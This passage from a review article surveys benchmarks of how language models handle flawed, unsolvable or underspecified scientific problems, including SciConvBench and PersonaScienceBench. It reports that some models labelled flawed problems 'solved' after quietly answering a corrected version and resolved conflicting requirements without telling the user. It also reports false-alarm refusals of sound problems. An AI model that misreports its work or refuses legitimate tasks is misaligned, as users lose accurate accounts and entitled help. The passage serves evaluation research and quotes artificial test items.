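|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 23 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
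| GPT-6-Sol | 23 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 27 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 | 26 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 22 | 24 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 10 | 0 | 14 |

Three models (GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.6-Sol and Opus 5.5) rejected all 30 flawed problems. Across all the models, those that were better at solving problems also tended to reject more of the flawed ones. The rank correlation between the two scores is 0.70, where 1 means both scores rank the models in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

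The relationship is much weaker among the five models that solved 13 to 19 problems. These models rejected between 3 and 28 flawed problems. GPT-5.5 solved 16 problems and rejected 28 flawed ones, while Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only 7.

Opus 4.8 solved 25 of the 30 sound twins but rejected the flawed versions of only 5 of those, so it's unlikely that it accepted the flawed problems because it didn't understand that kind of problem. GPT-5.5 solved 18 sound twins and rejected the flawed versions of 16 of them.

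GPT-5.5 also rejected 12 flawed problems whose solvable versions it had not solved. Stalled connections caused some of the failures on the solvable versions, but finding a flaw can also take less work than solving the problem. A model can reject a load that exceeds the collapse load by calculating only the collapse load, whereas a full solution requires four other answers as well.

### Recognizing a flaw and still reporting "solved"

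Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together missed 12 of the 90 flawed problems they received, although all 12 replies stated the flaw. In 11 of them, the model answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved".

Eight of these 11 replies were about the beam and its gauge. On the pair described above, Fable 5.1 called the reading "inconsistent" with the rest of the problem, ignored it, and gave the correct solution for a beam whose left end lifts. GPT-6-Astra found the same contradiction but reported "cannot solve" and gave no numbers. Two weaker models missed the flaw. Sonnet 5 treated the downward reading as proof that the end had stayed on the bed, and Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the reading.

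The two-span beam shows why it matters what a model does after it finds a flaw. One question asks for the bending moment, a measure of internal bending, that remains at the middle support after the load comes off. The remaining moment is

M_left = M(λ) − λM_E

Here λ is the load as a multiple of a reference load, M(λ) is the moment under that load, and M_E is the moment that the reference load would cause if the beam did not deform permanently. In one flawed problem, λ is 2.39, but the beam collapses before the load reaches that level.

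Opus 5 used the collapse load instead and answered 62.3 kN·m, which is correct for the largest load the beam can carry. Opus 4.8 also stated the flaw, but it took M(λ) at collapse and subtracted 2.39 × M_E, which gave 146.8 kN·m, a value that no state of the beam can produce. Both models reported "solved". On another problem, Opus 5 made the same mistake as Opus 4.8. That reply was the only one of the 12 that didn't answer a corrected version of the problem.

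An engineer who reads the whole reply may find a corrected answer more useful than a refusal, and "cannot solve" is an awkward label for a model that has found a sensible answer to a slightly different problem. But software that reads only the status would treat all 12 replies as normal solutions. In 5 of the 11 corrected replies, the model mentioned the correction only in prose, outside the structured answer that software would read. The correction is also a guess. If the user's mistake was in one of the loads, a model that ignores the gauge solves the wrong problem.

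Yang and Wang also ran an easier test with 52 standard mechanics problems and 20 pairs, in which some of the flawed versions lacked necessary data. Eleven of the 13 models that took it solved at least 45 of the 52 problems, but they often accepted the flawed versions. GPT-5.6-Sol rejected 13 of 20 and Opus 5 rejected 8. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 23 flawed versions and had stated the flaw in only 11 of them, so the pattern in their 12 earlier misses doesn't hold for every kind of flaw. One possible reason is that solving the harder beam problem requires calculating the lift, which exposes the contradiction, while a standard formula can produce an answer without exposing a flaw.

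The same models are good at finding errors when asked to look for them. Twelve of the 13 detected an error in at least 19 of 21 worked solutions that each contained one wrong step.

### A status called "flawed"

Yang and Wang then retested four Claude models with the original answer format and a new one. The new format replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a one-sentence reason. Neither format included an instruction to check the problem.

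The table lists the results for the original format first, then those for the new one. The last column counts the pairs in which the model both solved the sound problem and rejected its flawed version. Sonnet 5's results cover only 16 pairs because the researchers reached a usage limit.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Sound problems solved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
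| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, of 16 | 0 → 15 | 11 → 7 | 0 → 7 |

The new format led to a statistically significant increase in rejections for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which already rejected most of the flawed problems. Three models solved fewer sound problems. False alarms explain only part of that drop, because Opus 4.8 solved five fewer problems but raised only two false alarms. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

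The new status gave models a better way to report a flaw they had already found, but it probably also prompted them to look for one. With the new format, Opus 4.8 rejected all 30 flawed problems, although it had not stated the flaw in 15 of its 23 original misses. The list of defect types works as a hint, much as the "insufficient data" option did in Zhang and Li's experiment, so the near-perfect scores have the same limitation.

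The retest also showed that rejection scores can be unstable. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs. About a day later, with the same prompt and model name, it rejected 12, although it solved about as many sound problems as before. Yang and Wang could not tell whether Anthropic had changed the model or whether its answers vary that much. Opus 5 had led Opus 4.8 by 23 to 7 in the first test, but led by only 12 to 9 in the retest.

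### Evidence from inside smaller models

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked inside seven open models with up to 31 billion parameters for the difference between recognizing that a problem is unsolvable and reporting it. They used ReliableMath, a benchmark of 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants that leave out essential information or contain a contradiction.

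As a model works on a problem, it produces lists of numbers called hidden states. The researchers trained two simple classifiers, known as probes, on these numbers. The "knowledge" probe predicts whether the problem is solvable, and the "verbalization" probe predicts whether the model's response will treat it as solvable.

The researchers then told the models that a problem might be unsolvable. On Google's Gemma 4 31B, this hint changed the verbalization probe's prediction but not the knowledge probe's for 34.6% of the unsolvable problems, and the reverse happened for 6.6%. Hints therefore seem to change mainly what a model reports. But the knowledge probes are far from perfect, and a probe can detect information in the hidden states that the model never uses. A probe's correct prediction is therefore weaker evidence that the model recognized the flaw than a reply that names it.

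### False alarms

The open model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the 30 flawed mechanics problems, but it also rejected 14 of their 30 sound twins. Without the twins, it would have looked better at spotting flaws than Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 5, which rejected fewer of the flawed problems. Whenever it rejected a flawed problem, it cited only the difficulty of doing the calculation by hand, and it never named a flaw. It had also solved none of the 25 separate problems, so its "cannot solve" accurately described its own ability and gave no information about the problem.

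The other 13 models raised only 8 false alarms on 390 sound problems, about 2%. They named the planted flaw in 275 of their 279 correct rejections. For these models, the rejection score mostly measures whether they found the flaw.

Yang and Wang tested nine of the pairs with a prompt that offered the "flawed" status and also warned models to check for defects. GPT-5.5 had already rejected all nine flawed problems without the warning. With it, the model also rejected two sound problems, and the number of pairs in which it handled both problems correctly fell from seven to four.

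In *More Capable, Less Faithful*, Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026) found a related effect across languages when they translated ReliableMath into French and Greek and tested six open models. With an ordinary prompt, even the best models rejected only about a quarter of the unsolvable problems. Telling the models they could declare a problem unsolvable sharply raised the rejection rate for every model.

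Two of the six models were versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had adapted to French or Greek. When allowed to reject problems, each rejected more unsolvable problems in the language it was adapted to than in English, but also more solvable ones. The models were mostly more likely to reject any problem in that language, which would have looked like better judgment in a test with only unsolvable problems.

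### Unsolvable problems in research mathematics

Planted flaws may differ from the mistakes people make naturally. For the mathematics benchmark *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (May 2026) paid mathematicians to write difficult new problems and rejected some for containing a contradiction, lacking an assumption or having no unique answer. They turned 99 of these naturally flawed problems into a test of whether models notice that a problem is unsound.

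A model earns credit only if it says that the problem is underspecified or has no well-defined answer as written. A refusal that doesn't address the mathematics counts as wrong. Under this rule, gpt-oss-120b would have received no credit for its refusals in the mechanics test.

The researchers tested 11 models three times on each problem. These are the results for five of them, with averages on SOOHAK's 340 sound research-level problems for comparison.

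| Model | Sound problems, average | Unsound problems, average | Unsound problems, at least one success in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6% | 49.5% | 73.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 11.3% | 43.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% | 33.3% |

Every model identified fewer than half of the unsound problems on average. But GLM-5 identified 73.7% of them in at least one of its three attempts, so many of its failures were due to inconsistency.

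Models' scores on sound problems again only partly predicted their scores on unsound ones. GLM-5 had the best score on unsound problems but came ninth of 11 on sound ones. The rank correlation between the two average scores, calculated from the published results, is about 0.35, which is lower than in the mechanics study, although 11 models are too few for a precise estimate. More reasoning did not help gpt-oss-120b with unsound problems either. With greater reasoning effort and a larger output limit, the share of sound problems it solved at least once in three attempts rose from 18.5% to 29.7%, while the equivalent share for unsound problems fell from 60.6% to 55.6%.

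SOOHAK's weakness is that it doesn't pair its unsound problems with sound versions. Son and colleagues don't report how often models called a sound problem ill-posed, so GLM-5 may have led partly because it is more inclined to call any problem ill-posed. The models they tested are also old. The much newer GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected every flawed mechanics problem in the first test, so SOOHAK's finding that no model reaches 50% on unsound problems may no longer hold.

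### Training models to detect unsolvable problems

Developers can train models to reject impossible problems. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with two small Qwen3 models in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*. Their dataset contains solvable and unsolvable puzzles, plus contradictory versions of problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest.

One altered AIME problem asks for the largest four-digit number N that becomes divisible by 7 whenever one of its digits is changed to 1. It then defines Q and R as the quotient and remainder when N is divided by 1,000, and asks for Q + R. N is 5694, so Q is 5, R is 694, and their sum is 699. The alteration adds a false statement that N and Q + R leave the same remainder when divided by 7, but 5694 leaves 3 and 699 leaves 6. A model that never checks this statement would answer 699 and miss the contradiction.

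During training, a model received 1 point for a correct solution and 1 point for correctly declaring a problem unsolvable. It received nothing for a wrong solution and lost half a point for declaring a solvable problem unsolvable. It could also respond that a problem was beyond its ability, which earned a separate reward that depended on how often the model was succeeding.

Peng and colleagues used a short calculation to explain the penalty. Suppose a model believes that a problem is unsolvable with probability p, and that it gets a solvable problem right with probability ε. If ρ is the reward for a false alarm, then attempting the problem has the higher expected reward when

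(1 − p)ε > p + (1 − p)ρ

which is the same as

p < (ε − ρ)/(1 + ε − ρ)

For a weak model with ε = 0.1 and no penalty, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09. The model would do better to declare a problem unsolvable even if it gave the problem a 90% chance of being sound. With a penalty of ρ = −0.5, the limit rises to 0.6/1.6, or 0.375, so the model has reason to attempt many more problems.

After training, the 4-billion-parameter model detected 87.5% of unsolvable problems, up from 38.8%. Its accuracy on solvable problems also rose, from 43.4% to 69.4%, so the improvement did not come simply from rejecting more problems.

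The penalty worked only when the training data included unsolvable problems. Without them, a model could lose points for calling a problem unsolvable but never gain any. Trained this way, the 1.7-billion-parameter model almost stopped calling problems unsolvable. Its detection rate was 4.2%, compared with 68.8% when Peng and colleagues left out both the unsolvable problems and the penalty.

Most of the improvement was on the kinds of puzzle the models were trained on. On altered AIME problems, the larger model's detection rate for contradictions rose from 14.8% to 40.4%. On sliding-tile puzzles, which were not in the training data, it rose from zero to 15.8%.

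## SciConvBench: asking the user about missing and conflicting requirements

SciConvBench, which Somasekharan and colleagues released in May 2026, tests whether a model can repair a flawed scientific request by asking the user questions. The model questions a simulated user and then writes a full specification of the task, but it doesn't have to solve the task.

### How a case works

The benchmark divides a task in computational science into nine components. The table applies them to a simulation of water flowing past a cylinder.

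| Component | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find how often vortices come off the cylinder |
| Geometry | A cylinder 1 cm across in a wide channel |
| Governing model | Two-dimensional flow of an incompressible fluid |
| Properties | The density and viscosity of water |
| Boundary conditions | Water enters at 0.01 m/s |
| Initial conditions | The water starts at rest |
| Numerical controls | The mesh and the time step |
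| Outputs | A frequency in cycles per second |
| Tool settings | Options for a particular simulation program |

The researchers made each case by hand from a sound task in a textbook or an earlier benchmark, either removing information or adding conflicting statements. Experts who had not written the altered version checked that the flaw mattered scientifically and had a clear intended resolution. The 1,142 cases, 570 with missing information and 572 with conflicts, cover fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how quantities such as temperature vary in space and time.

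Each case runs as follows:

1. The model reads the flawed request and asks one question.
2. A simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers from the hidden complete version. If that version doesn't contain the detail, the simulated user tells the model to make a reasonable assumption.
3. The model asks further questions, one per turn, until it declares the task complete or reaches the limit of 11 turns.
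4. The model writes its final specification as a list of plain sentences.
5. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the conversation and the final specification with a list of the planted flaws.

No case has more than ten planted flaws, so 11 turns are enough for a question about each one and a final specification.

### One conflict, resolved in two ways

One case is about a hydraulic jump, the sudden rise in a channel where fast, shallow water becomes slow and deep. The water is 0.4 m deep and moves at 6 m/s before the jump. The user asks for the depth after the jump and tells the model to apply Bernoulli's equation, which assumes that the water loses no mechanical energy. A hydraulic jump dissipates a lot of energy, so engineers use the conservation of momentum instead:

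y₂ = (y₁/2) × (√(1 + 8Fr²) − 1), where Fr = V₁/√(gy₁)

Here y₁ and V₁ are the depth and speed before the jump, y₂ is the depth after it, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The Froude number, Fr, is about 3.03, which gives a y₂ of 1.52 m. Bernoulli's equation would give about 2.17 m, which is more than 40% too deep.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, also one of the models tested, pointed out that Bernoulli's equation assumes no energy loss and asked how to account for the loss. The simulated user agreed and told it to use the momentum equation. Gemini then asked whether the channel bed was horizontal. The user told it to assume something reasonable, and it wrote a specification based on the momentum equation. This is a grounded resolution because the model raised the conflict and the user settled it.

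If Gemini had written the same specification without mentioning the conflict, that would have been a silent resolution. The calculation would still have given 1.52 m, but the user might have gone on believing that Bernoulli's equation works across a hydraulic jump.

Gemini did resolve another conflict silently. The user asked for steady heat conduction in a slab, with "no time dependence", but supplied an equation for a temperature that changes with time:

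∂T/∂t = α ∂²T/∂x²

T is the temperature, t is time, x is the position in the slab, and α measures how quickly heat spreads through the material. Gemini asked for the slab's length and the temperature at each end. The simulated user told it three times to make a reasonable assumption. Gemini never asked about the contradiction. In its specification, Gemini replaced the equation with the steady version, d²T/dx² = 0, for a slab 1 m long with ends at 100 °C and 25 °C.

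The steady equation gives 62.5 °C for the middle of the slab. If the user had wanted the temperature ten minutes after heating began, this could be badly wrong. In steel, α is about 10⁻⁵ m²/s, so heat spreads roughly √(αt), or 8 cm, in ten minutes. The middle of the slab is 50 cm from either end, so it would still be at its starting temperature. A human rater accepted Gemini's choice of the steady version as correct, but a real user would not have learned that the request contradicted itself.

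Gemini sensibly asked for three values that the answer depends on, but it received no credit because the hidden "complete" version did not contain them either.

### Three rates

The judge makes three yes-or-no decisions about each case: whether the final specification fixes every planted flaw, whether the model raised every planted flaw with the user beforehand, and whether the specification preserves the task the user intended. Somasekharan and colleagues combine these decisions into three rates:

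- The final resolution rate is the share of cases in which the specification fixes every flaw and preserves the task.
- The grounded resolution rate is the share in which the model also raised every flaw with the user.
- The silent resolution rate is the share in which the specification fixes every flaw and preserves the task, but the model did not raise every flaw.

The final rate is therefore the grounded rate plus the silent rate. Four invented responses to the hydraulic jump problem show how the scoring works.

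| What the model does | Flaw fixed | Flaw raised | Task preserved | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the energy loss, then specifies the momentum equation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Final and grounded |
| Specifies the momentum equation without asking | Yes | No | Yes | Final and silent |
| Asks about the energy loss, then specifies a calculation of the loss instead of the depth | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
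| Specifies Bernoulli's equation | No | No | Yes | Neither |

Over these four responses, the final resolution rate is 50%, and the grounded and silent rates are 25% each. If a case has four gaps, and the model asks about three but correctly guesses the fourth, the whole case counts as silent.

### Results by field and flaw

The table shows results for three of the five models. It omits Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, which did not have the highest grounded rate in any row. Each cell gives the grounded rate followed by the silent rate, in percent.

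| Flaw and field | Cases | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing, fluid mechanics | 151 | 28.5 + 7.9 | 13.9 + 9.9 | 25.2 + 16.6 |
| Missing, solid mechanics | 228 | 38.2 + 4.8 | 27.6 + 2.2 | 43.4 + 6.1 |
| Missing, materials science | 130 | 66.2 + 5.4 | 52.3 + 5.4 | 48.5 + 10.0 |
| Missing, PDEs | 61 | 72.1 + 6.6 | 63.9 + 6.6 | 14.8 + 11.5 |
| Conflict, fluid mechanics | 155 | 51.0 + 2.6 | 65.2 + 2.6 | 46.5 + 9.7 |
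| Conflict, solid mechanics | 170 | 72.4 + 11.2 | 91.8 + 1.8 | 59.4 + 16.5 |
| Conflict, materials science | 174 | 47.1 + 15.5 | 61.5 + 13.2 | 52.3 + 15.5 |
| Conflict, PDEs | 73 | 42.5 + 26.0 | 86.3 + 5.5 | 0.0 + 31.5 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest grounded rate on missing information in every field except solid mechanics, where Sonnet 4.6 led. Gemini 2.5 Pro led on conflicts in all four fields. These models are now old. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found that Claude Opus 5.5 recovered 99% of the missing facts in a sample of the same tasks.

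Most models did better on conflicts than on missing information, but the scoring exaggerates the difference. The counts in the appendix imply that missing-information cases average about 3.7 gaps and conflict cases about 1.2 conflicts. A model with an independent 85% chance of handling each flaw correctly would get full credit on 85% of cases with one flaw but only 52% of cases with four.

Scoring each flaw separately removes this effect, and missing information is still harder than conflicts. GPT-5.2 resolved about 45% of individual gaps and 69% of individual conflicts through conversation. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were about 31% and 79%. This is probably because both halves of a conflict often appear in the request, whereas a model has to work out that something is absent.

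Models also stopped asking too soon, as they did on the logic problems that Huang and colleagues studied. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.5 turns on the missing-information cases, too few to ask about each gap separately, since these cases averaged 3.7 gaps. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.5 turns and reached the turn limit in 17.6% of these cases.

The five models were worst at resolving missing numerical and solver choices, such as the mesh and the time step. They resolved only 6% to 19% of these gaps through conversation, compared with 24% to 61% for the other components. When numerical choices conflicted, they resolved 50% to 88%. So they can recognize a bad numerical setting, but they seldom ask for a missing one. Many engineers wouldn't ask either, because they consider the mesh their own decision, but in the cylinder example a coarse enough mesh can suppress the vortices altogether.

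The most extreme result is Sonnet 4.6's on PDE conflicts. It asked no questions and resolved 23 of the 73 cases (31.5%), all silently. This may not be typical of the model, because it raised 50% to 60% of the conflicts in the other three fields. The judge also scored it at 0% for memory consistency on the PDE conflicts. This measure is meant to detect contradictions with what the user said earlier in the conversation, but the model had no answers to contradict because it hadn't asked anything. A fault in how these runs were set up or recorded could explain both numbers.

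### Figures that disagree

The best model on SciConvBench resolves a little under 30% of missing-information cases in fluid mechanics. The paper's discussion gives 29.8% and its appendix gives 28.5%. The abstract gives 52.7%, which is almost certainly wrong, since the discussion lists that figure as GPT-5.2's overall grounded rate.

The 52.7% seems to be a plain average over the four fields, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's corresponding 41.7% matches the average of four rates given elsewhere in the paper. This gives the 61 PDE cases as much weight as the 228 in solid mechanics. GPT-5.2's overall grounded rate is 45.6% if every case counts equally, based on the appendix's figures.

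Some of the final resolution rates in the appendix are impossible under the paper's definition. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a reported final rate of 84.5% on fluid mechanics conflicts, but the judge found that only 67.7% of its specifications preserved the user's task. A case must preserve the task to count as resolved, so the final rate can't be higher than 67.7%. The grounded and silent rates, 65.2% and 2.6%, add up to 67.7%, allowing for rounding.

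Wu and colleagues, who adapted the benchmark for their own study, describe an implementation that keeps one resolution score from before the check on the user's intent and another from after it. The likely explanation is that the appendix reports the earlier score as the final rate. The grounded and silent rates appear to include the check, so they are safer to use.

### Comparison with CLAMBER

Somasekharan and colleagues argue that scientific requests are harder to clarify than everyday ones. For comparison, they use *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about 12,000 queries. Roughly half of the queries are ambiguous in one of eight ways. For example, "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" leaves out the year.

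In the original CLAMBER tests, ChatGPT distinguished ambiguous queries from clear ones with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Somasekharan and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much newer model, on 115 selected CLAMBER queries, and it resolved 86.1% of them. On the missing-information cases in SciConvBench, they report rates from 18.2% in fluid mechanics to 65.6% in PDEs. The 86% result comes from their new run, although a figure caption attributes it to the CLAMBER paper.

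Part of the difference is due to the number of gaps, since CLAMBER pairs each ambiguous query with only one clarifying question. If Gemini had an 86.1% chance of resolving each gap in SciConvBench, it would fully resolve about 57% of cases with the average number of gaps. Its actual rate over all 570 cases was about 36%, so the scientific gaps seem to be harder, though by less than the headline comparison suggests.

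The selection of cases also widens the difference. After pilot tests, Somasekharan and colleagues removed cases that all the models handled well. This makes the benchmark better at separating models, but the scores underestimate how often a model would succeed on the unfiltered cases.

### Prompts that tell the model to ask

Somasekharan and colleagues obtained their main results with a "guided" prompt, which tells the model to act as an expert requirements analyst, identify critical missing information, check for contradictions and ask about them one at a time. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with an "unguided" prompt that does not mention missing information or contradictions.

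The guided prompt helped mainly with conflicting requirements. It raised Gemini's grounded rate by 18 percentage points in fluid mechanics and 11 in materials science, with smaller gains in the other two fields. For missing information, the guided prompt helped in fluid mechanics, but the unguided prompt did about as well or better in the other fields.

Even the unguided prompt tells the model to ask the questions it would "naturally ask before starting" instead of solving the task. Yang and Wang's mechanics prompt did not include this instruction. SciConvBench therefore measures how well a model chooses its questions when told to ask them, but it can't show how often the model would stop to ask during ordinary work.

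The guided prompt also encourages some of the behavior that the benchmark penalizes. If the user tells the model to make assumptions, the prompt instructs it to choose the physically correct option for the final specification. In the slab case, the simulated user three times told Gemini to make assumptions, and Gemini chose a consistent equation. Gemini should still have mentioned the contradiction, but it resolved it silently partly because it was following instructions.

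### Is a correct silent repair a failure?

Somasekharan and colleagues count silent resolutions against a model because users can't check an assumption they don't know about. They call such resolutions "a reproducibility risk rather than merely an interaction flaw". If a scientist publishes the original description of a simulation but not the choices the model made, another laboratory may make different choices and get a different result.

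Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, studied this risk with JutulGPT, an agent that builds simulations of fluid flow in underground rock. They found that filling the gaps in a description in different reasonable ways produced simulations that were physically valid but scientifically different. The simulator can check whether its equations are satisfied, but not whether the simulation matches what the user meant.

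Repeating the request won't reliably expose the assumption either. In tests reported in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), coding models wrote ten programs for each underspecified task. Depending on the model and benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks. A user who compared them would see no sign that the task had another reading. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025), however, found that models often guess unstated requirements correctly but not consistently, and that these guesses are more likely to get worse when the developer updates the model.

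The main objection is that a competent assistant relies on sensible defaults. Few users would want a question about whether an ordinary channel has a horizontal bed. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats asking as a choice with costs and benefits, and finds that it often has no advantage over acting immediately and letting the user correct the result. A simplified version of the rule is to ask when

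p × L > c

where p is the probability that the default is wrong, L is the cost of using the wrong default, and c is the cost of asking. Suppose a question takes the user one minute. If a default has a 5% chance of being wrong and an error would waste a ten-hour simulation, the expected loss is 30 minutes, so the model should ask. If the user would spot the error immediately and fix it in two minutes, the expected loss is six seconds, and the model should go ahead.

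Some missing values have no sensible default, so a model that doesn't ask for them has to guess. In one materials science case, the user wants to know how much of an alloy solidifies as a eutectic, a fine mixture of two solids that forms at a particular composition. The alloy contains 30% of metal B, but the user doesn't name either metal. Gemini asked for the compositions of the eutectic and the other solid. The user's figures were 40% and 12%, so the answer is (30 − 12)/(40 − 12), or 64%.

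Other planted gaps are hardly gaps. In the paper's example of a silent resolution on missing information, which involves an L-shaped structure, the planted gaps are which two outer edges are fixed and whether the inner edges are free of load. But the request, as quoted in the appendix, gives the fixed edges as "x=0 and y=0", and engineers normally treat an edge as free if nobody mentions a load or support there. Gemini specified both correctly without asking, as a human assistant probably would have, and the benchmark counts this as a silent resolution.

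A model can also use a default and tell the user about it. JutulGPT either asks about an ambiguity or resolves it and records the assumption in a log. The log is useful, but it omits choices set by the simulator's own defaults. SciConvBench gives no grounding credit for an assumption that first appears in the final specification, even if the model labels it clearly. The guided prompt makes it hard to state the assumption earlier, because every turn before the final specification must contain only a question.

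Resolving a problem without telling the user is therefore much harder to justify when requirements conflict than when a routine detail is missing. A user who leaves out a standard detail may be happy with the standard value, but one who asks for Bernoulli's equation across a hydraulic jump has made a mistake and is likely to repeat it if nobody points it out. The silent resolution rate counts both cases equally.

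### How reliable is the judge?

Somasekharan and colleagues compared the judge with one human expert on 80 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's conversations. The two agreed on final resolution in 87.5% of cases, but on grounding in only 71.2%. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47 for grounding. Agreement over the whole benchmark may be higher, because the researchers deliberately filled the sample with many silent resolutions and other difficult cases. But the average silent rates are only about 7% for missing information and 13% for conflicts, so errors in judging grounding could change them considerably.

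In the hydraulic jump case, the human rater and a Claude judge gave Gemini credit for raising the conflict. A GPT-5.2 judge did not, even though Gemini's first question was about the energy loss.

Agreement was worse on whether the specification preserved the user's task, with a kappa of 0.09. A case must pass this check to count toward any of the three rates, and the low scores in fluid mechanics depend heavily on it. GPT-5.2 asked about 66% of the missing items in fluid mechanics and 61% in solid mechanics, yet its grounded rate was about 10 percentage points lower in fluid mechanics. The judge decided that 47% of GPT-5.2's fluid mechanics specifications preserved the task, compared with 92.5% in solid mechanics. The models may have drifted from the task more often in fluid mechanics, but the judge may also have been stricter there.

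Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own conversations and its competitors', which could have raised its scores on conflicting requirements. The comparison with the human expert can't rule this out, because it includes no conversations by other models. In other robustness checks on the same 80 cases, using a different model to play the user or rewording the guided prompt changed Gemini's overall grounded rate by less than 4 percentage points.

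### Sound requests, real users and solvers

Every case in SciConvBench has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms, where a model questions a request that is already complete. These are a practical risk. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave an agent 50 written briefs for designing mechanical parts. When the agent could question a source that held the correct facts, the answers fixed its remaining errors, but the agent also asked about briefs that were already complete.

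Somasekharan and colleagues also have not measured how many of the planted flaws a scientist would raise, so it is unclear whether a grounded rate of 45% is poor. An expert might skip many of the numerical questions and score badly on them.

Real users may have less patience than the simulated one, but studies outside this benchmark suggest they don't mind good questions. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants whose assistant asked clarifying questions were slightly more satisfied than those whose assistant did not (average ratings of 5.3 and 4.9). They also felt it understood their requirements better, but did not trust it significantly more. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reports that people using an assistant trained to clarify answered fewer questions, wrote longer answers and got better results. Which questions an assistant asks may therefore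 matter more than how many.

SciConvBench also stops before any simulation runs. A specification can resolve every planted flaw and still contain a mesh that is too coarse or a setting that the program rejects. Running a solver would catch some of these errors, but not all. *Reliability by Architecture* (2026) warns that mistakes in a setup written by a language model can go undetected even when the simulation finishes. In Yang and Wang's design study, the agent's wrong specifications passed the automatic checks that the problem was properly formulated.

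Somasekharan and colleagues warn against treating a high score as evidence that an assistant is ready to do science autonomously. The benchmark tests one form of conversation and, in their words, "does not certify scientific correctness, safety, or downstream decision quality". They add that developers could optimize models for the simulated user without making the models better at working with human experts.

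## PersonaScienceBench: newer models and different simulated researchers

SciConvBench tested five models that are now old, and its simulated user had no particular background or temperament. In late 2026, Wu and colleagues released PersonaScienceBench, which covers 23 models, most of them much newer. It turns 200 tasks from five scientific benchmarks into conversations with simulated researchers who differ in background and manner, while each task and its grading stay the same.

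### Who knows what

An agent does the scientific work, a simulated researcher discusses it with the agent, and an evaluator grades the result. Each has different information:

- The agent has the request, the files and tools it may use, and the researcher's messages.
- The researcher has some background on the task, a personal profile that the agent never sees, and whatever the agent chooses to share.
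- Only the evaluator has the reference answers and hidden tests.

Each source benchmark supplies 40 tasks, and what the researcher knows depends on the source.

| Source | What the agent must produce | What the researcher knows |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryBench | A hypothesis that a dataset supports | Background knowledge of the field |
| BixBench | An answer to a biology question, from data | The layout of the files, which the agent can also inspect |
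| EXP-Bench | The design of an experiment, without running it | Fixed requirements of the setup |
| ASI-Bench | The results of a scientific computation | Optional advice on the method |
| SciConvBench | A full specification, from a flawed request | The complete or corrected specification |

In the first four, the agent submits a plan for approval, carries it out and then submits its results for review. The rules require these exchanges, so they don't show whether an agent would have consulted anyone on its own.

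The SciConvBench tasks keep their original format, in which the agent asks up to ten questions and then writes a final specification. The agent's prompt still includes an instruction to address missing or contradictory requirements. However, the researcher now answers in character, and the model under test plays both the agent and the researcher. In the original benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user for every model.

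Wu and colleagues use four profiles:

- a Hindi speaker with a business background who prefers brief, direct messages
- a Russian-speaking electrical engineer who wants concrete detail
- a Spanish speaker from finance who writes formally and indirectly
- a Mandarin-speaking agronomist who values accuracy and familiar methods

In a fifth setting, the researcher has no profile. A profile typically lists about 200 attributes, and these sometimes conflict. The agronomist, for example, is over 85 and retired but works nine to five. The profile affects how the researcher communicates but doesn't change what the task requires.

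### Fact recovery and overall performance

For the SciConvBench cases with missing information, Wu and colleagues report fact recovery:

fact recovery = 100 × (withheld facts the agent recovers)/(withheld facts the task requires)

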